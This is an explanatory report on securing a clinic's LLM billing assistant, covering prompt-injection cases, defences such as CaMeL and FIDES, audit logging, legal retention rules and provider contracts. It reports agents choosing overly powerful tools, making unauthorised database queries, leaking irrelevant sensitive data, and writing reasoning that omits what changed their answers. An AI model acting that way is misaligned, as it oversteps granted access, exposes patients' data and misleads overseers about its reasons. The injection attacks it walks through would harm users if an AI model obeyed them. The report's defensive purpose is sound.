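In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C argued that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one databases got for SQL injection, so organisations should make attacks less likely and less harmful, mainly by using ordinary code to limit what the system can do. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model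 may be the wrong tool.

David C also passed on a rule from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, the rule would disable the billing assistant. Once a stranger's payment reference entered the context, the assistant would lose all its privileges, because the stranger has none. The clinic would have to strip the references out or have a separate model read them.

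Official advice has since become more cautious about agents. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries, including the NCSC, published the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to dig.watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies want organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad access to sensitive data. An assistant that reads diagnoses fits that advice poorly. On 20 August, the NCSC added interim advice urging organisations to limit access, monitor activity and be able to shut agents down immediately, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, adds that each agent should have its own identity and that organisations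 shouldn't rely on a model's built-in safety features.

### Filtering what the model can retrieve

The clinic can use permission-aware retrieval for documents. The application labels each passage with the people who may read it and sends the user's identity with every search. The database leaves out passages that user may not read before any text reaches the model. When Dana asks about refunds, the manager's notes on a colleague's sick leave stay out of the context, so no phrasing of her question can extract them.

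The best place to check access rights is the database engine. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites an experiment by Budigi and Sirigiri in which engine-level rules cut leakage between customers of a shared system from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

That result depends on correct labels. The survey also describes defences that remained vulnerable after a researcher randomly corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels, and a real office's permissions may contain at least as many errors. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that in a shared conversation, the system has to check everyone's access rights. If Dana asks a question in a group chat and the system checks only her rights, a receptionist in that chat could read something that only Dana is allowed to see. Even then, the check doesn't control what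 happens to data that a user is entitled to retrieve. Dana may be allowed to open Byrne's bill, but the assistant could still copy the diagnosis into a letter to Byrne's employer.

### Credentials and sessions

The clinic could issue the assistant a new credential each time Dana opens a patient's account, instead of giving it a permanent login that can be used to read everything. The credential might let the assistant read only Byrne's charges, and only for ten minutes. It would belong to the assistant but include Dana's name, so the database log would show both. An overnight run that prepares every patient's statement would still need a broad credential.

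Palumbo and colleagues tested a similar limit on a team of agents that research drug side effects. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database of drug labels, and the approval covered only that agent's current session. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With enforcement, the system blocked every unauthorised attempt, and the agents then asked for approval and tried again. The agents' answers were correct in every trial with or without enforcement, but enforcement increased the average trial time from 59 to 67 seconds.

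The clinic shouldn't let the model choose how much power to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) offered eleven models a choice between weaker and more powerful tools in tasks that the weaker ones could complete. According to a follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), the models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, did so more after a tool failed, and improved only slightly when told to follow least privilege. Labelling each tool with its privileges helped more, especially together with the instruction. Withholding the powerful tool helps most, since the model then can't choose it.

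Narrow access rights can fail if the policy that defines them is incomplete. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested limits on delegated authority by inserting malicious tool calls directly, as though an attacker already controlled the model. Eighteen attacks succeeded despite enforcement, four of them because the policy had omitted a dangerous combination of actions.

Isolating sessions means giving each user a separate context, memory and temporary storage, so that nothing Dana discusses can appear in a colleague's answer. The separation must also cover ordinary components such as caches and connections, where the 2023 ChatGPT fault occurred. Starting a new context for each patient would also keep Byrne's record out of Dana's later questions. Shared memory undoes this separation. Palumbo and colleagues found that in OpenClaw, a personal agent framework, shared memory created a hidden channel between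 parties who should have been separate.

### Tools and outbound connections

An assistant without an email tool can't email a record to a thief, and a firewall that allows only listed addresses stops it from contacting others. But attackers can use the permitted routes, as the EchoLeak attack did with an approved Microsoft service. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) points out that connection rules alone can't stop an agent from oversharing with an approved recipient. If the clinic lets the assistant send email, planted text can lead it to include Byrne's diagnosis in a plausible message.

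Agents also overshare when there is no attacker. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three older models 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a user's cancer hospital. A weather service needs only the city, but an agent may send the hospital's name and address, which suggest a diagnosis. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained sensitive data that the tool didn't need. With explicit privacy instructions, the share fell to between 36% and 76%, depending on the model.

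Li and Xu then built a program that sits between the model and its tools and trims each request, for example by replacing the hospital with "New York". On 307 calls, it cut their measure of exposure by 81% to 92%, and the calls still worked. The program has no randomness in its basic form, but it can also miss sensitive data, with detection rates from 43% to 70% depending on the kind of data. For the clinic's own tools, fixed fields would be more reliable than detecting sensitive text afterwards.

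### Tracking where data came from

A firewall can't distinguish an email containing Byrne's diagnosis from one containing the clinic's opening hours. Information-flow control addresses this by attaching labels to data and having ordinary code check them before each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that works this way. FIDES labels each item with who may read it and whether it came from a trusted source.

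Suppose a context contains *n* items, and *R*ᵢ is the set of people who may read item *i*. Nobody can be sure which items influenced the model's output, so the code assumes that all of them did. The people who may receive the output are therefore those who may read every item:

*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

If Dana and her manager may both read Byrne's charges, but only the manager may read the sick leave notes, then only the manager may receive an answer from a context that contains the charges and the notes. Similarly, one untrusted payment reference makes the whole context untrusted, and a strict policy would then forbid the assistant to send any email for the rest of the conversation. The rule is safe but quickly becomes inconvenient.

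CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, avoids much of this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to email Byrne a summary of her March charges.

1. A planning model reads Dana's request, but not the bill, and writes a short program: fetch the bill, summarise it, and email the summary to the address on file.
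2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the bill.
3. A second model, with no tools, reads the bill and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and checks those labels against a policy before it sends the email.

Text planted in the bill could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a second email, addressed to the attacker, because the planning model finished writing the program before any model read the bill.

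This guarantee covers the sequence of actions but does not ensure that the text the model writes is true. Planted text could still turn the summary into a phishing message, as in the Bunq test, or influence which branch of the program runs. For example, if Dana's request led to a program that refunds any bill marked as disputed, a stranger might trigger the refund by writing that the bill is disputed. These designs also have to trust some components. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which builds on FIDES, assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools themselves are trustworthy.

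The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the data, including a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to a third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data separately.

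### What does the protection cost?

AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, Slack and travel tasks, measures both security and usefulness. Palumbo and colleagues used it to compare several defences with GPT-4o, an older model. Each configuration in the table also repeated the user's request after every batch of tool results, which helps the model stay on task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
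|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Tools limited to those a model judged relevant | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FIDES's information-flow rules | 0.3% | 33.2% |
| Rules on the origin of each action and its details | 0.2% | 62.5% |

The strict rules stopped nearly all attacks but also blocked half or more of the ordinary tasks. Rules on individual actions gave about the same security and allowed almost twice as many tasks, because they could permit a safe email even after the agent had read untrusted text. The remaining attacks affected the agent's final written answer, which the system didn't check. For the third row, the researchers applied FIDES's rules inside their own system rather than testing FIDES itself. FIDES can hide untrusted results from the planning model, and Costa and colleagues found that with policies enforced it completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks than a basic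 agent using GPT-4o.

CaMeL adds less security to newer models because they already resist most attacks without it. Using a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and never with multi-CaMeL. Older models account for much of the 12.9% average. Without CaMeL, the rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1, 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. On a separate test of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

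The researchers warn against concluding from those figures that a clinic using GPT-5.5 would give up many tasks under CaMeL only to prevent attacks that already fail. In large tests, attackers who adapt to the model have broken every leading model. CaMeL's guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, which a measured success rate can't account for.

The loss also depends on the task. Dana's question about two bills has predictable steps, so a planning model can write the whole program in advance. For a request to follow the instructions in an insurer's letter, the program can't be written until something has read the letter. The clinic's routine questions should therefore lose less than a general assistant would. Enforcement improved results in one of the customer service tests by Palumbo and colleagues. Agents handling airline bookings completed 81.5% of their tasks with enforcement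 and 74.7% without it, partly because the system returned the reason for blocking an action and the agents could then correct it.

*APPA* (2026) likewise lets an agent recover from a blocked action instead of stopping. It completed 64% to 91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. Such improvements also matter for security, because *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) found in field tests that overly narrow rules lead developers to turn the protection off.

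### Do agents use only the data they need?

Access rights limit what an agent can reach, but minimisation also requires it not to use information it doesn't need. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 246 tasks on copies of real websites. Each task came with a chat or document that mixed useful facts with irrelevant sensitive ones. In one, an agent had to approve a code change using a conversation that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. The agents disclosed irrelevant details in roughly 10% to 46% of tasks, depending on the model. A detailed privacy prompt with worked examples reduced this to between 6% and 18%, but every agent then completed slightly fewer tasks.

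Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked models whether sharing the details would be appropriate, and concluded that the models' answers overstate how well they behave. The comparison seems to contain an error, because its scores for the agents' behaviour match their task completion rates elsewhere in the paper. Using the privacy scores from the main results instead, GPT-4o still scores much lower for its behaviour than for its answers (64% against 92%), but the two Llama models score higher for their behaviour.

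Newer models still leak information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in simulated email, calendars and other office software. The agents' leak rates ranged from 32.5% of tasks, for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, to 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, so the software around a model also affects how often it leaks. These rates overstate the danger in ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked something.

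The agents were best at withholding obvious secrets. They leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details, 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. The clinic's assistant might similarly keep Byrne's card number private but reveal her Thursday appointment.

Wang and Zhang also measured what agents read. Across five models and 389 tasks, 79.2% of the protected facts entered the context, and agents disclosed at least one in 46.8% of tasks. Telling agents to respect privacy lowered the disclosure rate only to 43.0%. A test of the final messages alone would have missed much of this access, as with Copilot's summaries of confidential emails. *GapLeak* (2026) finds that least-privilege instructions help only partly while agents can still access sensitive sources.

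### Where do model-based filters help?

A second model can check the messages that the first one sends. Wang and Zhang had a model examine each outgoing message and either pass it, block it or make some details vaguer. This reduced the share of tasks with a leak from 46.8% to 17.8%, with almost no change in how helpful the agents were. But the checking model failed to register 29.5% of the protected facts that the agents had read. The system also lets messages through if the check fails, so Wang and Zhang advise against relying on it to stop an attacker.

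A language model is too unreliable to be the only control on access. *ARBITER* (2025) used a model to decide which documents each role could access, and it was right 85% of the time. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 requests a day would get 150 wrong decisions. Some would block legitimate work, and others would disclose files to people who shouldn't see them. Attackers can also reword a request in endless ways to get past a filter, and David C warns buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

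Filters are useful where nobody can write an exact rule. Code can remove the diagnosis field from Byrne's record, but it can't easily recognise a doctor's remark about a biopsy in the free-text notes on a bill, which a model often can. If the clinic runs that filter after the database has applied Dana's permissions, any remark the filter misses is about a patient whose bill she was already allowed to open.

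## How can a system with variable output be audited?

Auditors of the clinic's assistant test whether its controls work before anything goes wrong, and reconstruct who saw what after an incident. Both were fairly easy with Dana's old billing program because it had a fixed permission table and a log. With the assistant, a test covers only some of the many possible answers, and a log of the records it fetched doesn't show what it told Dana.

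### What does a clean test prove?

Suppose the clinic tries out its filter for card numbers in 3,000 test conversations and finds no leaks. If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of leaking, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest leak rate that the test leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

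The clean test therefore can't rule out a leak rate of about 0.1%, or 1,000 leaks in a million conversations. The real rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the clinic has no evidence of that. The upper limit on the leak rate after a clean test is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so it would take about three million clean trials to show that the assistant leaks at most once in a million conversations.

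Even the 0.1% figure is too optimistic unless the trials resemble real use. If a tester writes 30 questions and asks each one 100 times, the test includes 3,000 conversations but only 30 questions. If all 30 turn out to be safe, nearly 10% of the questions that clerks ask could still cause a leak. The tester also needs a reliable way to spot leaks. If a script searches the answers for card numbers and misses one leak in five, the bound rises to 0.125%. When a test finds a leak, developers may fix the wording that caused it and run the same questions again. A clean second run is weak evidence because they have adjusted the system to those questions.

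An attacker needs only one success. The 63% chance of at least one leak in 1,000 answers, at 0.1% each, assumed that the answers were independent, but real attackers learn from each refusal. They keep the wording that came closest and change the rest, so their chances improve as they go. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of those defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but they had been tested against attacks that weren't designed to beat them.

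A tester can still check every combination of role and field in the billing tool's ordinary code. The clinic would be better off basing its case on that check and presenting the 3,000 conversations as evidence about the filter behind that code.

### Why do answers vary at the lowest temperature?

Even at a temperature of zero, when the software picks the highest-scoring token at every step, the same context often produces different answers. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an openly available model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different outputs, a figure that Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) repeats. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

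The variation starts with rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits will add 0.4 to 100 and get 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A model computes its scores through enormous numbers of such additions, so changing the order of the additions can change a score slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to swap them, and everything after the swapped token may differ.

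The lab found that answers vary mainly because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison, 2025), not because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, as engineers had commonly thought. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. Dana's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the clinic doesn't control and usually can't see.

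The lab rewrote the calculations to give the same result for any batch size, and all 1,000 outputs then matched. The developers of SGLang, open-source software for running models, added this approach to it later that month. Morph, which sells a model for editing code, says full determinism adds about 34% overhead.

A clinic that runs its own model could accept that tradeoff. An investigator could then replay an old request and get the original answer, provided the clinic had kept the exact input, model and software. Customers of a shared service usually don't have this option. Repeatable output also does little for testing, because the answer to one wording of a question is still a poor guide to the answer when a clerk words it differently.

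Model updates are a bigger problem for old test results. The 3,000 conversations tested one model with one system prompt, one set of tools and one filter. If the provider replaces the model, the new version might leak more or less, and the old result doesn't show which. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November, so a clinic that always used the newest version would have needed three rounds of tests in about five months. The continued validation that the PCI Security Standards Council recommends is practical only if the clinic automates the tests.

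Rerunning the tests will catch a large change but can easily miss a small one. If an update doubled the leak rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number of leaks in 3,000 conversations would rise from three to six, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

### What should the log contain?

The clinic can't count on getting the same answer again, so it has to record things that an investigator could have worked out from the query when the clinic used the old billing program.

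| Log entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| User, patient account and time | Who asked, and about whom |
| Model version and settings | Which test results apply |
| Version of the system prompt | What instructions the model had |
| Retrieved documents, with their versions | What text entered the context, including any planted text |
| Tool calls and the access decision on each | What the assistant requested and what the database allowed |
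| Output and recipient | What the assistant disclosed, and to whom |

The list of documents is especially useful after a prompt injection. If an investigator finds hostile text in a payment reference, the clinic can search the log for every other conversation that included the same reference. But without a record of the output, the investigator can show only what the assistant could have disclosed, and the clinic would have to assume Dana might have seen everything in the context.

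PCI DSS requires daily log reviews, and free text is slow to read, so the clinic might use a second model to summarise it. The PCI Security Standards Council permits this, but says that in the worst case the AI system would keep reporting that everything is fine when some entries need attention. Simple rules on the structured entries, such as an alert when one clerk opens 100 accounts in an hour, don't have that weakness.

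### Is a model's written reasoning good evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Council suggests logging it where possible. An investigator who reads "the insurer's note asks for the full record, so I will include it" knows to check the note. But the written reasoning may leave out what actually influenced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are old now, and newer ones may mention such hints more often. The experiment still shows that a plausible explanation can omit the text that changed the answer, which is the text an investigator needs to find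 after a prompt injection.

Some providers also give customers only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out more. The reasoning can repeat Byrne's diagnosis even if the final answer doesn't, so logging it can create another copy of sensitive information.

The clinic should treat logged reasoning as a lead and look for better evidence of the cause. It could run the suspect request 200 times with the insurer's note in the context and 200 times without it. If the assistant discloses the record in 60 of the runs with the note and in none of the others, the note almost certainly influences disclosure, whatever the model wrote about it. Chen and colleagues used the same method to identify the influence of their hints. It works only if the log preserved the documents.

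### How long should the clinic keep it?

Prompts may contain card numbers and diagnoses, so logging them in full conflicts with the duty to keep no more data than necessary. The rules also set different retention periods for different kinds of records.

| Source | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, 10.5.1 | At least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available | Audit logs |
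| HIPAA, 45 CFR 164.316(b)(2) | Six years | Documentation that the Security Rule requires |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(e) | No longer than the purpose requires | All personal data, including personal data in logs |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | At least six months | Automatic logs of high-risk systems |
| OpenAI's standard API terms in 2025 | 30 days | Inputs and outputs in OpenAI's own logs |

HIPAA sets no explicit period for keeping activity logs, but some organisations keep them for six years in case a regulator counts them as required documentation. The clinic also could not use the provider's logs as its own, because they are deleted after 30 days, eleven months sooner than the card standard allows.

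The conflict is limited because PCI DSS's twelve-month retention period applies to log entries such as the user, the time and the record, not to the text of every prompt. The Council advises logging prompts but doesn't say how long to keep them. A clinic can therefore keep a minimal event log for a year and delete the conversations much sooner without breaking any of these rules.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*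 gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. For AI covered by EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

An assistant that explains bills is probably not high-risk. If the clinic also used it to decide which Irish patients may pay in instalments, that could count as assessing creditworthiness, which the Act lists as high-risk.

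### The ChatGPT logs in court

A court may also override a company's decision about how long to keep its logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT, and other publishers later brought similar suits. The plaintiffs sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, so some of the evidence was disappearing. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

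The order affected people who were not parties to the lawsuit. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. Customers with zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store prompts or answers, were unaffected because there was nothing to preserve. For everyone else, OpenAI had to keep chats even after users deleted them from their accounts.

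OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to websites that the publishers had listed.

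The European exception depends on where the request came from, not on whom the text describes. If Dana had pasted Byrne's bill into a personal ChatGPT account in Boston in June 2025 and deleted the chat the same day, OpenAI would have had to keep the chat, even though Byrne lives in Galway. In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data.

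The publishers also obtained a large set of chats. They first asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and later accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, telling the court that this would be "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a US district court (OpenAI, 2025). Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, finding that she had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the chats (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026)). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

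OpenAI and the publishers still dispute whether OpenAI obeyed the preservation order. In a motion for sanctions on 9 July 2026, the publishers alleged that OpenAI had kept deleting logs and therefore had to replace over a million of the 20 million sampled chats (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also alleged that OpenAI had made tens of billions of chats unsearchable by compressing them. OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. The main question, whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful, was also undecided on 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

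The dispute over compressed chats is a warning for the clinic, because a log that takes weeks to search is of limited help after an incident. PCI DSS requires three months of logs to be immediately available for this reason.

### Redaction, short retention and split storage

Redacting the log is the most obvious remedy. The clinic could strip card numbers before it writes an entry, which the card standard already requires in some form. Removing everything that might identify a patient is riskier for the audit. When OpenAI first handed over the sample in December 2025, an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per chat. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on 22 January, according to the News Plaintiffs.

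The clinic could avoid some of that damage by replacing Byrne's name with the same code wherever it appears. An investigator could then follow one patient through the log without knowing who she is. A separate key would link the code to her name, so the log would still contain personal data under the GDPR. Redaction can also miss details. OpenAI's account of the lawsuit, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, describes removing personal details from the sample and tightly controlling access to it, including limits on copying and printing.

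Deleting outputs sooner leaves less for a thief or a court to obtain, but companies often learn of a flaw long after attackers could have used it. Aim Labs found EchoLeak in January 2025, and the public heard of it in June. A company that kept its assistant's outputs for only 30 days could not have checked in June whether anyone had used the flaw in February.

The clinic could deal with most of this by splitting the log in two. One store would record events, including the user, the model version, the tool calls and the document identifiers, and the clinic would keep it for at least a year. The other would hold the encrypted prompts and outputs. Very few people would have access to it, and the clinic would delete each conversation after perhaps 90 days. The event log could record which version of Byrne's bill the tool returned instead of copying her charges, because the billing database already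 keeps the bill. If a vulnerability like EchoLeak were discovered late, the clinic could still identify the conversations that included a suspicious document, though it would no longer have the older answers.

This arrangement costs more to build than a single log, and the clinic would have to justify its choice of 90 days under the GDPR. The events also remain sensitive, since an entry showing that Dana opened a person's bill reveals that the person is a patient. The clinic also needs a way to suspend deletion for particular records, because once it reasonably expects a lawsuit in the United States, it must preserve the relevant ones even if its schedule would delete them.

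## Can a company rely on its contract with the model provider?

The clinic can delete its own copy of a conversation after 90 days, but the model provider has received the same text on servers the clinic can't inspect, so the clinic has to rely on the provider's promises. Payment, health and privacy rules all require the clinic to get those promises in writing, but even with a signed contract, it still has its own duties under each set of rules.

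### What must the contract contain?

Section 164.504(e) of the HIPAA rules requires the clinic's business associate agreement with the provider to state the permitted uses of the data. The agreement must also require the provider to protect the data and report unauthorised uses, and it must bind subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the agreement ends, the provider must return or destroy the PHI if that is feasible.

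A model provider has to sign a business associate agreement even if it promises to store nothing. HHS exempts "conduits" such as the postal service and internet carriers because they only transport data, whereas a model provider processes the record to produce an answer. HHS's 2016 guidance on cloud computing even treats a company that holds only encrypted PHI, without the key, as a business associate.

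Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract under which the processor acts only on the clinic's documented instructions, keeps the data secure, allows audits, and deletes or returns the data when the service ends. The provider can't treat Byrne's bill as anonymous even though it doesn't know who she is, because a processor's data is judged from the controller's perspective. If the provider breaks the contract by using the clinic's prompts for its own purposes, such as training, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

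The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a transfer occurs whenever an organisation bound by the GDPR sends personal data to a separate company in a non-EU country, wherever the sender is. The rules can therefore apply even if the clinic and its provider are both American and the text goes from Boston to a data centre in Virginia. The clinic could use the standard contractual clauses that the European Commission published in 2021, which organisations outside the EU may also use. The two companies would then have to assess whether US law, especially on surveillance, could stop the provider from complying with the clauses.

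Under Requirement 12.8, the provider must acknowledge in the written agreement that it is responsible for the card data it handles. Providers usually show that they comply by supplying an attestation, which is a signed summary of an assessment. The clinic should check that the attestation covers the model service, because a large cloud company may have had only some of its products assessed.

### What does the contract shift?

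| Rules | The provider takes on | The clinic keeps |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Direct liability for its own violations | Risk analysis, the minimum necessary limit, and a duty to act if it learns that the provider is persistently breaking the agreement |
| GDPR | Its own security duties, and liability to the clinic for its subcontractors' failures | The choice of a provider with sufficient guarantees, proof of compliance, and exposure to patients' claims |
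| PCI DSS | The requirements that the agreement assigns to it | A yearly check on the provider, and its own compliance |

The three sets of rules require different amounts of supervision. HHS does not expect a clinic to monitor how its business associates carry out their safeguards, but the card standard requires a yearly check, and a controller under the GDPR must be able to show at any time that its processor offers sufficient guarantees. A clinic that signs the agreement and never checks on the provider may therefore satisfy this part of HIPAA but fail to meet the card standard and the GDPR.

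The contract may also cover less of the clinic's losses than the clinic expects. Commercial software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the clinic pays $6,000 a year and the provider leaks the records of 5,000 patients, the clinic could recover at most $1.20 per patient under such a cap, unless it had negotiated a higher limit for data breaches.

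The model provider may use subcontractors the clinic has never heard of. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that an incident at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, exposed some chats between users and the assistant in Notion, a note-taking product. The users' agreement was with Notion. The clinic should ask for the full list of subcontractors and for notice of any additions, which Article 28 requires anyway.

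### What do the main providers promise?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have different terms for consumers, businesses and developers. The table gives the terms each company published in 2025.

| Service | Trains on inputs? | How long it keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Plus | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | The customer's administrators decide |
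| OpenAI API | Not by default, since March 2023 | Up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user allows it | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise up to 30 days after deletion |
| Claude Enterprise | Not by default | The customer's administrators decide |
| Claude API | Not by default | Up to 30 days, or two years for text flagged as breaking the usage policy |
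| Gemini app | Yes, unless the user turns activity off | 18 months by default, and up to three years for chats that human reviewers see |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Not without permission | The customer's administrators decide |
| Gemini API, paid tier | No | 55 days, for abuse monitoring |

Terms can change quickly. Anthropic introduced training on consumer chats and the five-year retention period in August 2025. The clinic should check the current terms before it signs and keep a dated copy of the version it relied on.

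The business services keep prompts mainly to monitor for abuse. Providers look for people using their models to write malware or plan violence, and staff may read the conversations that automated systems flag. A provider's employee could therefore see Byrne's diagnosis without anyone breaching the contract.

OpenAI and Anthropic grant approved API customers zero data retention, which removes most of this storage. Anthropic still keeps some data, for example the results of its safety classifiers, though these are not the prompts themselves. Zero data retention also rules out features that depend on storage. OpenAI's terms excluded uploaded files, its hosted document search and batch jobs (requests it processes later in bulk).

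Those exclusions matter for health data because OpenAI's business associate agreement for the API covered only the features eligible for zero data retention. A clinic with a valid agreement can therefore still break HIPAA by using a feature it doesn't cover. For example, if the clinic put its billing correspondence into OpenAI's hosted search, it would send PHI to a feature outside the agreement. OpenAI didn't offer the agreement for ChatGPT Business, which a small clinic might well buy. Anthropic's agreement excluded its consumer plans, and Google's excluded cloud features still in preview.

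### Two million decoys

A customer usually can't tell whether a provider keeps these promises. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an attempt to find out. HD Moore is chief research officer at the security company Dragos and created Metasploit, a widely used tool for testing computer systems by attacking them. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent popular AI services nearly two million prompts, each containing decoy secrets such as a web address or a key to an empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) account.

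Faisal explains that the team put each secret in a single prompt to a single provider, and that Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it. If somebody tried a key, the team could trace it to the prompt and provider.

In *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, Constantin (2026) reports that the team found attackers stealing data from at least three companies that host models. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, in late October, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows. They tested some of the planted keys within hours and used them to look for more credentials. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the hosts were handling them at the same time.

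*Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) notes that some of the stolen keys were in requests the provider had refused before any model ran. The attackers must therefore have been collecting text as it entered the provider's systems. A promise not to store prompts after answering does not protect text collected at that point, and in two of the three breaches some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention flag.

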